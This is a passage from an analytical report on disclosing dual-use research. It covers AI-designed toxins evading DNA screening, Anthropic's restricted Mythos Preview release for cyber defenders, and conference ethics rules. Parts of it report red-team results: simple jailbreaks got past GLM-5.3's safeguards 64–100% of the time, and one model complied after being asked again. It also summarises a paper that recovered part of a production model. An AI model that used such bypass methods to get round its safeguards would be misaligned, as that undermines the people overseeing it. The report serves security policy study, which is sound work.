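The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy specialists, who gave conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could check the work and build better defences. Others thought an engineered pandemic would be so catastrophic that nobody should ever share this kind of information. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, heard both views put strongly. She works at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

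The researchers assessed how much each part of their material would help an attacker who already had the free design software. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening tools, had used similar reasoning when the group was deciding whom to tell. He argued that keeping people out achieved nothing if they could repeat the experiment within a few hours. Shevlane and Dafoe had recommended this test of counterfactual possession, and applying it led to more openness. Alexanian says that the *Science* paper restored a lot of information missing from the preprint.

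According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since he was trying to stop attackers from reproducing it. On the podcast, he recalled that the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had left out. Their request was reasonable, because outsiders cannot judge whether a patch works without seeing what it was tested on.

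The solution was tiered access, a form of structured access in which the conditions depend on how sensitive the material is. *Science* agreed to publish *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) while IBBIS held back part of the data and code. Horvitz believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

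### Who can see the withheld material

IBBIS holds three tiers of restricted material. The least sensitive contains the rewritten protein sequences, which would save an attacker the work of producing them. The next tier adds the screening results for each sequence. These are more dangerous because an attacker without them would have to guess which designs would pass, and each flagged order risks an investigation. The most sensitive tier contains the team's complete software, which could produce new variants.

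Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and planned use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Alexanian describes the process as looking for reasons to refuse people, on the assumption that most researchers with a real use for the data should get it. Applicants without an institution can explain why they have none. Refused applicants receive a list of reasons and can reply if they think IBBIS has made a mistake. Approved users sign an agreement, tailored to the material, that includes a promise not to share it.

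IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation is to take over its role if IBBIS closes. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. Horvitz modelled it on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University.

In 2012, officials gave up on a similar plan to control access to the H5N1 details because no agency would run it. The Paraphrase team had a willing organisation, funding and more than a year to settle the rules. The hazardous parts were also easier to separate from the rest of the paper. Readers can understand that screening failed and that a patch improved it without seeing 76,080 sequences, whereas the methods and mutations were central to the flu papers. Tiered access still depends on the committee's judgment and on users keeping their promises, and IBBIS cannot recover a leaked file.

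Few university groups could spend so long on one publication or endow an archive for it. Alexanian hopes later teams will reuse the system and finish sooner, and said in 2025 that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements for other people's data. The clearest later use is by the original team, which also placed the data from its 2026 follow-up study with IBBIS.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026) extends the idea from data to design tools. It proposes tighter limits on access to riskier tools, balanced against fair access for scientists. Such limits would have come too late to prevent the ricin experiment, which used models that anyone could already download.

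### Why the repair was so quick

The weakness was in a small number of programs, so Horvitz could contact the two suppliers and the developers of four tools, then reach dozens of other companies through the IGSC. He did not have to warn every laboratory or persuade the public to change its habits. Once a supplier installs an updated tool, the tool checks every later order without any effort from the customer.

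Secrecy was more useful here than in the Linux case, where the fix was public and revealed the flaw. DNA customers do not normally receive the supplier's screening software, so they cannot compare the old and new versions. This advantage disappears if the software is public. Secrecy also worked because nobody had published the weakness and no known attack required an immediate warning.

Defenders also had more time because, as Alexanian points out, a biological design does no harm until someone makes the protein or organism. An attacker who learned of the weakness would still have had to buy the DNA, produce the protein and find a way to use it, whereas someone with a software exploit can often attack the same day.

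There may also be very few attackers. Diggans told Michigan Public that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, and he thought the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA could be close to zero. The referral count leaves out orders that Twist's software missed and anyone who bought from another company, but it suggests that suppliers do not face constant attacks like those on computer networks.

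Unlike some software makers, the companies also wanted the fix. Diggans welcomed Microsoft's approach and said he was glad Microsoft had got there first. David Relman of Stanford University recalled an earlier study in which an AI system proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours. Those researchers also withheld the dangerous structures, but published their result as a warning, without a fix.

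### Companies that do not screen

A patched screening tool offers no protection when a supplier doesn't use it. IFP argues that gaps in screening coverage are a more urgent problem than evasion by AI, because nobody needs a clever design to get an order past a supplier that doesn't screen. It cites a disputed 2025 study and several unpublished ones as evidence that screening across the industry is inadequate. Suppliers have little commercial reason to improve, since screening costs money and mostly benefits other people.

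Suppose that half of all suppliers screen orders and that an attacker chooses a supplier at random. Tools that catch 97% of dangerous orders would stop the attacker 48.5% of the time. Perfect tools would raise this only to 50%, but extending the existing tools to 80% of suppliers would raise it to about 78%. Attackers who knew which suppliers screened would not choose at random, so IFP wants to keep them uncertain. In IFP's model, protection improves quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen.

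On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, life scientists with federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. The policy also requires benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, to block jobs that verified software has not authorised. It takes full effect in October 2027.

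NIST will also test the tools and suppliers by trying to get past them, which would provide the independent checking that the Paraphrase Project lacked. But the testing depends on funding, and a later administration could change the policy. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, although bills in both houses of Congress could close that gap.

Certification could create a new information hazard. IFP warned in June that a public list of suppliers that screen would help attackers find the ones that don't. But funded scientists need to know which suppliers are certified. A law that covered every supplier would mostly remove this conflict, at least within one country.

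The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are making similar efforts, which Hopkins (2026) examines in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She argues that US rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. IFP found at least one German supplier that had already adopted a better tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

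### Designs unlike known proteins

The patches still rely on some resemblance to proteins already known to be dangerous. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire, who considered the study a reason for awareness and not alarm, told the Science Media Centre that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has yet designed will be a significant challenge. Casadevall asked which other vulnerabilities remained undiscovered. A rule that requires a countermeasure for the capability in a paper would not address those, since it covers only the weakness its authors found.

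Diggans wants researchers to repeat the test every six months, because the design software in the *Science* paper was already two years old when the paper appeared. In a follow-up published in July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues gave the four patched tools a harder task, screening only short pieces of the rewritten sequences. Two performed well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

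This is good evidence that the patches were not narrowly fitted to the original test. It is weaker evidence about newer AI, because the team took its pieces from the old variants and used only those that at least three of the four tools had already caught. Diggans's question about newer design software therefore remains unanswered.

Wittmann and colleagues expect screening tools based on resemblance to become less effective as design software improves. The present tools will fail if AI can one day produce working proteins that look almost nothing like natural ones, which current models seem largely unable to do. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, but nobody has a version ready for everyday use. Short pieces of DNA may be especially hard to judge this way, so suppliers may also have to consider the customer and the customer's other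 orders.

Developers of design software could help by watermarking its output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use the watermark to learn where a design came from. But an attacker can choose a model that adds no watermark, including the open-source models that Wittmann used in 2023, so suppliers could not treat an unwatermarked sequence as safe.

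## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

The Paraphrase team could restrict its data but not the protein design software, which anyone could already download. Anthropic had more control over its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because nobody could use it without the company's permission. The model could find flaws in widely used software and build working exploits for them with almost no human help. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, hoping they would fix the flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

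In this case, the dangerous capability also works as the countermeasure, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the people who have to fix it. Defenders therefore needed time rather than a separate invention.

### Lending a model without handing it over

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. A developer can publish the model as a file that people can inspect, copy and share, or keep the file on its own servers and let people send requests over the internet. Shevlane compares the second option to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

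He prefers it because publishing part of a technology rarely separates good uses from bad ones. It shuts out people who know too little to use the technology at all, but anyone who can use it can usually misuse it too. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

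A developer also can't take back a published file or stop people from sharing it, and the restricted protein data carries the same risk.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the software, for instance by training the model to refuse some requests, or enforce them through procedures such as checking applicants, monitoring requests and blocking people who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, partly because OpenAI had no such controls over the versions it published.

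Keeping the model on the developer's servers makes both sets of controls easier to apply. Users have no copy to alter, and the developer can change the rules if a use proves dangerous. Users might still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, so developers may limit how many requests each person can make. Running the servers is expensive for a university group. Shevlane suggests a shared organisation that would host models for many developers and decide consistently who may use each one.

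### An early warning for defenders

Structured access leaves open who should hear about a dangerous model first. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a warning system after interviewing 66 experts for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure to the abilities of AI models.

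In their scheme, a finder, such as the developer or an outside tester, reports evidence of a dangerous ability to a coordinator, ideally a US government office. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to defenders who can act on it. If a model can help design pathogens, the defenders might include DNA synthesis companies, which could improve their screening. If a model can break into computers, the defenders might include the agencies responsible for power and water systems. The warning gives defenders time only if attackers don't know the ability exists or can't get a model that has it.

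One of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios resembles what happened two years later. In it, a leading company discovers during training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result, and federal agencies use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile country develops a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

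Anthropic's case began similarly, but the company did most of the coordinator's work itself. It discussed Mythos Preview with US officials, gave selected organisations access, and announced the model and the access programme on the same day. After that, attackers knew what such a model could do and lacked only access to one.

O'Brien and colleagues identified reasons companies might not report to a government, including fear that officials would leak trade secrets. Their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, also deals only with US companies, US law and the US government, although the people who maintain the world's software live in many countries.

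### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

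The announcement described three of the model's finds, all of which maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

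On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, across more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company wrote that day that it did not yet have strong enough safeguards to give everyone a model this capable, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

The following week it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to all users. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. It released a second version, Mythos 5, only to Glasswing partners. Outsiders had very little time to find out what had changed since 2 June.

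Anthropic soon suspended access to both models, on 13 June, after the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government used export controls, which had also stopped US officials from sharing the full bird flu papers with selected foreign scientists. The order came eleven days after Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, so it threatened to shut out some of the defenders the programme was meant to help. By October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

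### Proving a discovery without revealing it

In April, Anthropic couldn't publicly describe most of the flaws it had found because maintainers had not fixed them yet. Anyone can claim to have found thousands of secret flaws, so Anthropic published a hash for many of them, which would let it prove later that it had already found them.

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. Anthropic uses one called SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to write a second text that gives the same string.

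To commit to a discovery, the finder writes a description of the flaw, computes its hash and publishes only the hash. Once the maintainer has fixed the flaw, the finder publishes the description. Anyone can then hash the description, and if the result matches the published hash, the finder must already have had that exact description when the hash appeared. If the description is short or predictable, an attacker could discover it by hashing likely guesses until one matched. Finders can prevent this by adding random characters to the description before hashing it.

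A hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, since the hash of a page of nonsense looks like any other. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of many guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's public ledger makes this harder because withdrawn entries stay on the list with their hashes, marked as withdrawn, so outsiders can count them.

Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries in the ledger on 2 November. Before the company notifies a maintainer, an entry gives only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity after it sends the report. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. Readers must take the dates partly on trust, since they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. To prove when Anthropic knew of a flaw, an outsider would need an old copy of the page.

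### Fixing takes longer than finding

Anthropic has also published running totals for the open-source projects it scans. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), focused on flaws of high or critical severity, which made up 6,202 of the 23,019 possible flaws Mythos Preview had found by then. The November figures cover all severities and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May, high and critical only | 2 November, all severities |
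|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 75 | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November. The two percentages cover different sets of flaws, so they don't show that repairs slowed.

The number of fixed flaws also depends on the definition of "fixed". Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. It doesn't know how many users have installed the fix, and it may miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Counting only repairs with a public advisory would have lowered the May total from 75 to 65.

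In May Anthropic argued that the count was low partly because many maintainers were still within its 90-day deadline. The deadline explains less of the November figure, although many of the reports were still recent then. False alarms also explain little of it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. If 6% of those were wrong, the same rate as among the findings that outside firms checked, fewer than 200 would be false alarms. Some real flaws will also stay unfixed because the maintainer considers them harmless in practice.

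The bigger problem is that people have to do most of the work after the model finds a flaw. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. This step limits how many flaws Anthropic can report, and by November thousands of confirmed findings had not reached a maintainer. The maintainers, often volunteers, were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. Several told Anthropic they had too little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

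Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Its 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. At two weeks per flaw, a lone maintainer fixing that many one at a time would need 15 weeks, longer than the 90-day deadline and far longer than the 30 to 45 days Anthropic will allow from January. Larger projects can work on several flaws at once, but some also receive many more reports. The encryption library wolfSSL accounts for 13 of the public records in Anthropic's list.

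A developer can search for flaws faster by paying for more computing. Repairs are harder to speed up, because someone who knows the code must check that each change removes the flaw without breaking something else.

Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows how much it helps when developers can test their own software with the model. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. By contrast, maintainers had fixed only 75 serious flaws by late May across all the open-source projects Anthropic was scanning. Mozilla didn't have to wait for an outsider's report or persuade someone else to act on it, and it could release all the fixes together.

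The comparison is only suggestive, because the 271 flaws may include minor ones and Anthropic didn't say how many others Mozilla had found but not yet fixed. But other companies also fixed their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool called Claude Security, its customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Even a quick fix takes time to reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that a freely downloadable model built attacks on six recent Firefox releases by using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

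### What outsiders could check

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) was unconvinced by the May update. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

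Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, which would have helped attackers, but that reason does not cover everything it left out. In its May update, it reported that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software but did not say how many they had fixed. That number would have been the best single measure of whether the programme worked, and publishing it would have given attackers almost no information.

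Some of the evidence has since become public. By November the ledger included flaws with published records. One, which Claude or another assessor had rated critical, was in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Outsiders can study these flaws and compare them with what the maintainers published. The published flaws are a small share of the total, and probably an unrepresentative one, because details come out sooner when a project fixes its code quickly.

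Schneier gave no data for his claim about other models. The best independent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured.

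This does not fully contradict Schneier. AISI's tests include finding flaws, but much of what they measure is the ability to exploit them and to carry out long attacks on simulated networks. A model could be far ahead at exploiting flaws and carrying out attacks but only slightly ahead at finding flaws in real software. The GPT-5.5 result also shows that Anthropic wasn't the only company with such a model for long. But the ability to carry out attacks matters more when deciding whether to release a model publicly, and the evidence on that ability supports Anthropic's caution.

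### Who decides which defenders get access

Anthropic chose its partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people through few partners, because a fix to a widely used program helps everyone who installs it. But it does little for a hospital or town council that depends on software written only for its own use.

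The programme also remained small compared with the need. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. In June the programme had about 200 partners, at most about one for every thousand that would need them.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access gives developers too much power. He replied that publishing a model doesn't solve this problem, because it lets people use the model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. He also argued that powerful organisations often benefit most from technology that is available to everyone. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor its staff, who can't monitor their employer in the same way.

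His second argument is weaker for hacking tools, because they let a small criminal group threaten a large company. The first is a good argument for public rules. Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets access. Anthropic also proposed in April that an independent organisation might eventually run work like Glasswing, but for the time being Anthropic, which sells its models, was deciding which defenders to help. Once their free credits ran out, it planned to charge them $25 for every million tokens, or pieces of text, they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced.

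Access now works more like an application process. In October Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, so that security professionals can apply for the level their work requires. Accepted applicants get models that block fewer security-related requests. The Glasswing partners are moving into a tier called Specialized Access. OpenAI has its own programme for defenders, Daybreak.

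The Chinese company Z.ai combined checks on users with an open release. When it announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*. It also delayed the public release by about two weeks for further security checks, after which people could download the model's parameters and run it themselves. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented this as a challenge to Mythos Preview's restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

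Z.ai's argument addresses a gap in Glasswing, but two weeks is about as long as it takes to patch one serious flaw. The company also said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. These protections are hard to enforce when the model runs on someone else's computer. In tests for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

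Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that result, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when testers asked again.

### How long the head start lasted

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had an advantage until attackers could get a comparable model without safeguards. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's parameters in late August, just under five months after the Glasswing announcement.

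Independent estimates suggest a similar or slightly longer period. In July, AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considered the second comparison weaker because there were fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

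In October, Barry estimated how far GLM-5.3 trailed closed models in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. He works with Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from several hacking tests into one score. GLM-5.3's score matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early October and early November.

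So the head start probably lasted between five and seven months, or a few weeks more for partners who had the model before April. That estimate is an average across many skills, and an attacker only needs a model good enough to exploit a particular flaw that nobody has fixed. Better-funded attackers may not have had to wait for an open-weight model, if they could steal a closed one or get past its safeguards.

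Keeping Mythos Preview private still gave defenders an advantage in June 2026, though only for a few more months. AISI's results showed that the best open-weight model that month was comparable to closed models from before Mythos Preview. This suggests that commentators who already thought the restrictions were pointless were too early, including Uren (2026), who argued that month in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had nearly caught up with the best closed ones.

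Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, questioned whether the delay had mattered, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Earlier in the autumn, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's parameters in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month when he made that argument, and he saw little public evidence of serious harm. He returned to the question on 30 October, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software that people were calling "Black October", and largely kept his view but admitted to being nervous about it.

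Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, a criminal would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website. But the lack of disasters in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release is poor evidence about the danger in April. By late August, Glasswing partners had been searching their software for about five months and had presumably repaired many of the worst flaws. If so, the lack of disasters could mean either that the danger was always smaller than people feared or that the head start worked. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many serious flaws the partners fixed and how many of those GLM-5.3 could have found.

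For open-source software, the head start was too short to clear the backlog. Even if all 629 repairs came after the April announcement, maintainers made only about 90 a month. At that pace, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years. Maintainers will probably get faster, and they can fix the most dangerous flaws first, but a few more months of restricted access would have done little to reduce the backlog. Doubling the monthly repair rate would have done far more. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users. It was also talking to other organisations about reviewing and patching open-source software on a much larger scale.

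## What conferences and journals ask of authors

Anthropic could decide alone how to release Mythos Preview, but academic researchers usually need other people's approval to publish. Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, where volunteer reviewers judge each paper and a few program chairs make the final decisions. The chairs could in principle reject every capability paper that lacks a countermeasure.

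No leading conference requires AI capability papers to publish matching detection or mitigation methods. NeurIPS and ICML, which cover machine learning, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language technology, mostly ask authors to think about harm. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, has been stricter about insisting that authors warn the people who can fix a flaw.

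### The rules in 2026

| Conference | Discussion of harm | Countermeasure | Warning affected parties | Paper without a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist question | Expected for high-risk models that authors release, otherwise optional | Expected for security flaws | Usually still eligible |
| ICML | Required, but often one stock sentence | Strongly encouraged | No rule of its own | Usually still eligible |
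| ACL | Checklist question | Suggested | No specific rule | Usually still eligible |
| USENIX Security | Required appendix | Authors describe what they did to reduce harm | Expected for security flaws unless authors justify a delay | Eligible, but hiding a flaw from its maker can mean rejection |

NeurIPS (2026) comes close to a pairing requirement in two places. It says authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and that authors whose work could open security holes should "recommend or implement" protection. Both standards are easy to meet, because a code of conduct that users must accept counts as a safeguard and recommending a protection takes one sentence. In its checklist, NeurIPS asks only for a "best faith effort" on safeguards and lists publishing a defence with an attack as one of several things authors could discuss. The chairs reject papers that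 omit the checklist, but answering "no" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection.

NeurIPS also tells authors how direct a danger has to be before they need to mention it. Someone who improves an image generator might point out that it could produce deepfakes, but someone who invents a faster way to train any neural network doesn't have to mention that it would help forgers too. This spares most researchers from pointless speculation. It also means nobody has to take responsibility for the general improvements that gradually make forgery cheaper.

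ICML requires every paper to include an impact statement. Authors who see nothing unusual about their work may copy a sentence the organisers supply, which mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." In its *Research Ethics*, ICML strongly encourages authors to propose mitigations where feasible, but they need not fully address speculative misuse of general methods. In 2024 ICML wanted papers on weapons applications to include reasonable recommendations for reducing the risks, but it now says only that authors "may" suggest some.

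ICML also now publishes each accepted paper's original submission, including supplementary material, alongside the final version. If an ethics reviewer persuades the authors to remove a dangerous detail as a mitigation, readers can still find it in the original. The call for papers makes no exception for hazardous material.

ACL's conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which asks authors whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. Authors can answer "no" if they explain why, though the editors reject papers that systematically leave out explanations. Authors may also cite earlier work on mitigations, including defences published with attacks. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) tells reviewers that an ethics section isn't mandatory and that its absence doesn't justify a special ethics review.

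USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required authors to add an appendix on who their research might harm, what they had done about it and which harms remained. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Authors who found a vulnerability were expected to report it immediately and to say in the paper whom they had told and what happened. Reviewers could reject the paper if the authors hadn't told anyone before submitting and had no convincing ethical argument for waiting. The paper could still appear before the software's maker had finished a fix.

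USENIX also let authors withhold attack code until defenders had protection in place, as long as they explained why. This pairs the most dangerous part of a paper with a defense and lets the rest appear on time.

USENIX has since relaxed its rules. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), published in July for the 2027 conference, strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. The organisers expect most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks. They can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The detailed passage on disclosure is now in older guidelines, which they encourage but do not require authors to consult.

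At the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, special ethics reviewers only advise, and program chairs reject papers on ethical grounds only in extreme cases. ACL gives ordinary reviewers and chairs more freedom to reject a paper for ethical reasons. NeurIPS can also impose heavier penalties than rejection for breaking its code of ethics, such as withdrawing a paper's published status or informing the authors' universities.

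Journal editors have reached different decisions about dangerous biology. *Science* accepted restricted access to the data behind the study of AI-designed toxins. In 2018, as Partnership on AI recounts, another journal published a method for making horsepox virus, although microbiologists feared the method could help someone recreate smallpox.

### What authors write when asked about harm

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of these statements. Authors wrote about topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some suggested ways to reduce the harm. The statements varied widely in how specific they were and how certain the authors sounded.

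*AI Ethics Statements* collects the statements from all of that year's papers, nearly 1,900 (Ashurst et al., 2022). It compares how willing authors in different fields and countries were to discuss harms as well as benefits, and concludes that a requirement like this needs clear guidance, open discussion and a reason for authors to take it seriously. A bland statement is safer for an author than one that describes a serious danger, which gives reviewers something to object to.

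In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the required statement with the checklist. NeurIPS (2021) explained that authors had wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The organisers hoped authors would address possible harms, but asked them at least to document those harms, with minimal burden. ACL Rolling Review based much of its checklist on this one.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, made six recommendations that year. Partnership on AI addressed two to each of three groups:

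- Researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers, and should make it normal to discuss its later consequences.
- Heads of research groups should review possible consequences earlier in a project, and should praise staff who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should judge how well authors engage with consequences, and should set up a separate review for risky papers.

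None of the six recommendations makes a countermeasure a condition of publication. Early review is the most useful for pairing capability papers with countermeasures, because it leaves more choices than reviewing a finished paper, as it did in flu research. Praise from a supervisor would also help with the incentive problem Ashurst and colleagues identified, because researchers would get some credit for admitting a danger.

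The best recent evidence on checklists comes from EMNLP, one of ACL's largest conferences. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the conference would publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) then examined the checklists of 3,214 papers, each with 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers.

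They found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. Of the explanations for answering "no", 44.9% were poor, often very short or empty. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions, such as an answer to a detailed question that conflicted with the answer to the general question above it. All these papers had been accepted, so reviewers and chairs had let the answers through.

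The 53% figure somewhat overstates the evasion. Many language papers have no obvious potential for misuse, and ACL Rolling Review expects much of the work it receives to be basic research. A paper on the grammar of a little-spoken language, for example, can reasonably report no risks. Empty explanations are harder to excuse, because authors had to give a reason and the organisers had threatened to reject papers that systematically failed to give one.

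Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study of an older reproducibility checklist, covering 10,405 submissions. Papers with more "yes" answers had a higher acceptance rate, and some authors gave the same answer to every question. Authors who noticed the link with acceptance would have a reason to answer "yes", and might do so because they think reviewers want it. The link doesn't prove that answering "yes" helps, since careful researchers may both answer "yes" more often and write better papers.

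Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for checklist explanations and closer scrutiny of risks. Closer scrutiny would probably help more, because researchers have already built an AI tool that drafts checklist answers, which makes a minimum length easy to meet. If a requirement to publish matching detection or mitigation methods were enforced in the same way, authors would probably submit countermeasures of the same quality as their checklist answers.

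### A paper that went further

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) shows what careful authors can do without a strict rule. Companies that sell access to a language model normally keep its parameters secret. For less than $20, the team recovered the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid requests and analysing the numbers that came back. That layer alone doesn't give an attacker a working copy of the model.

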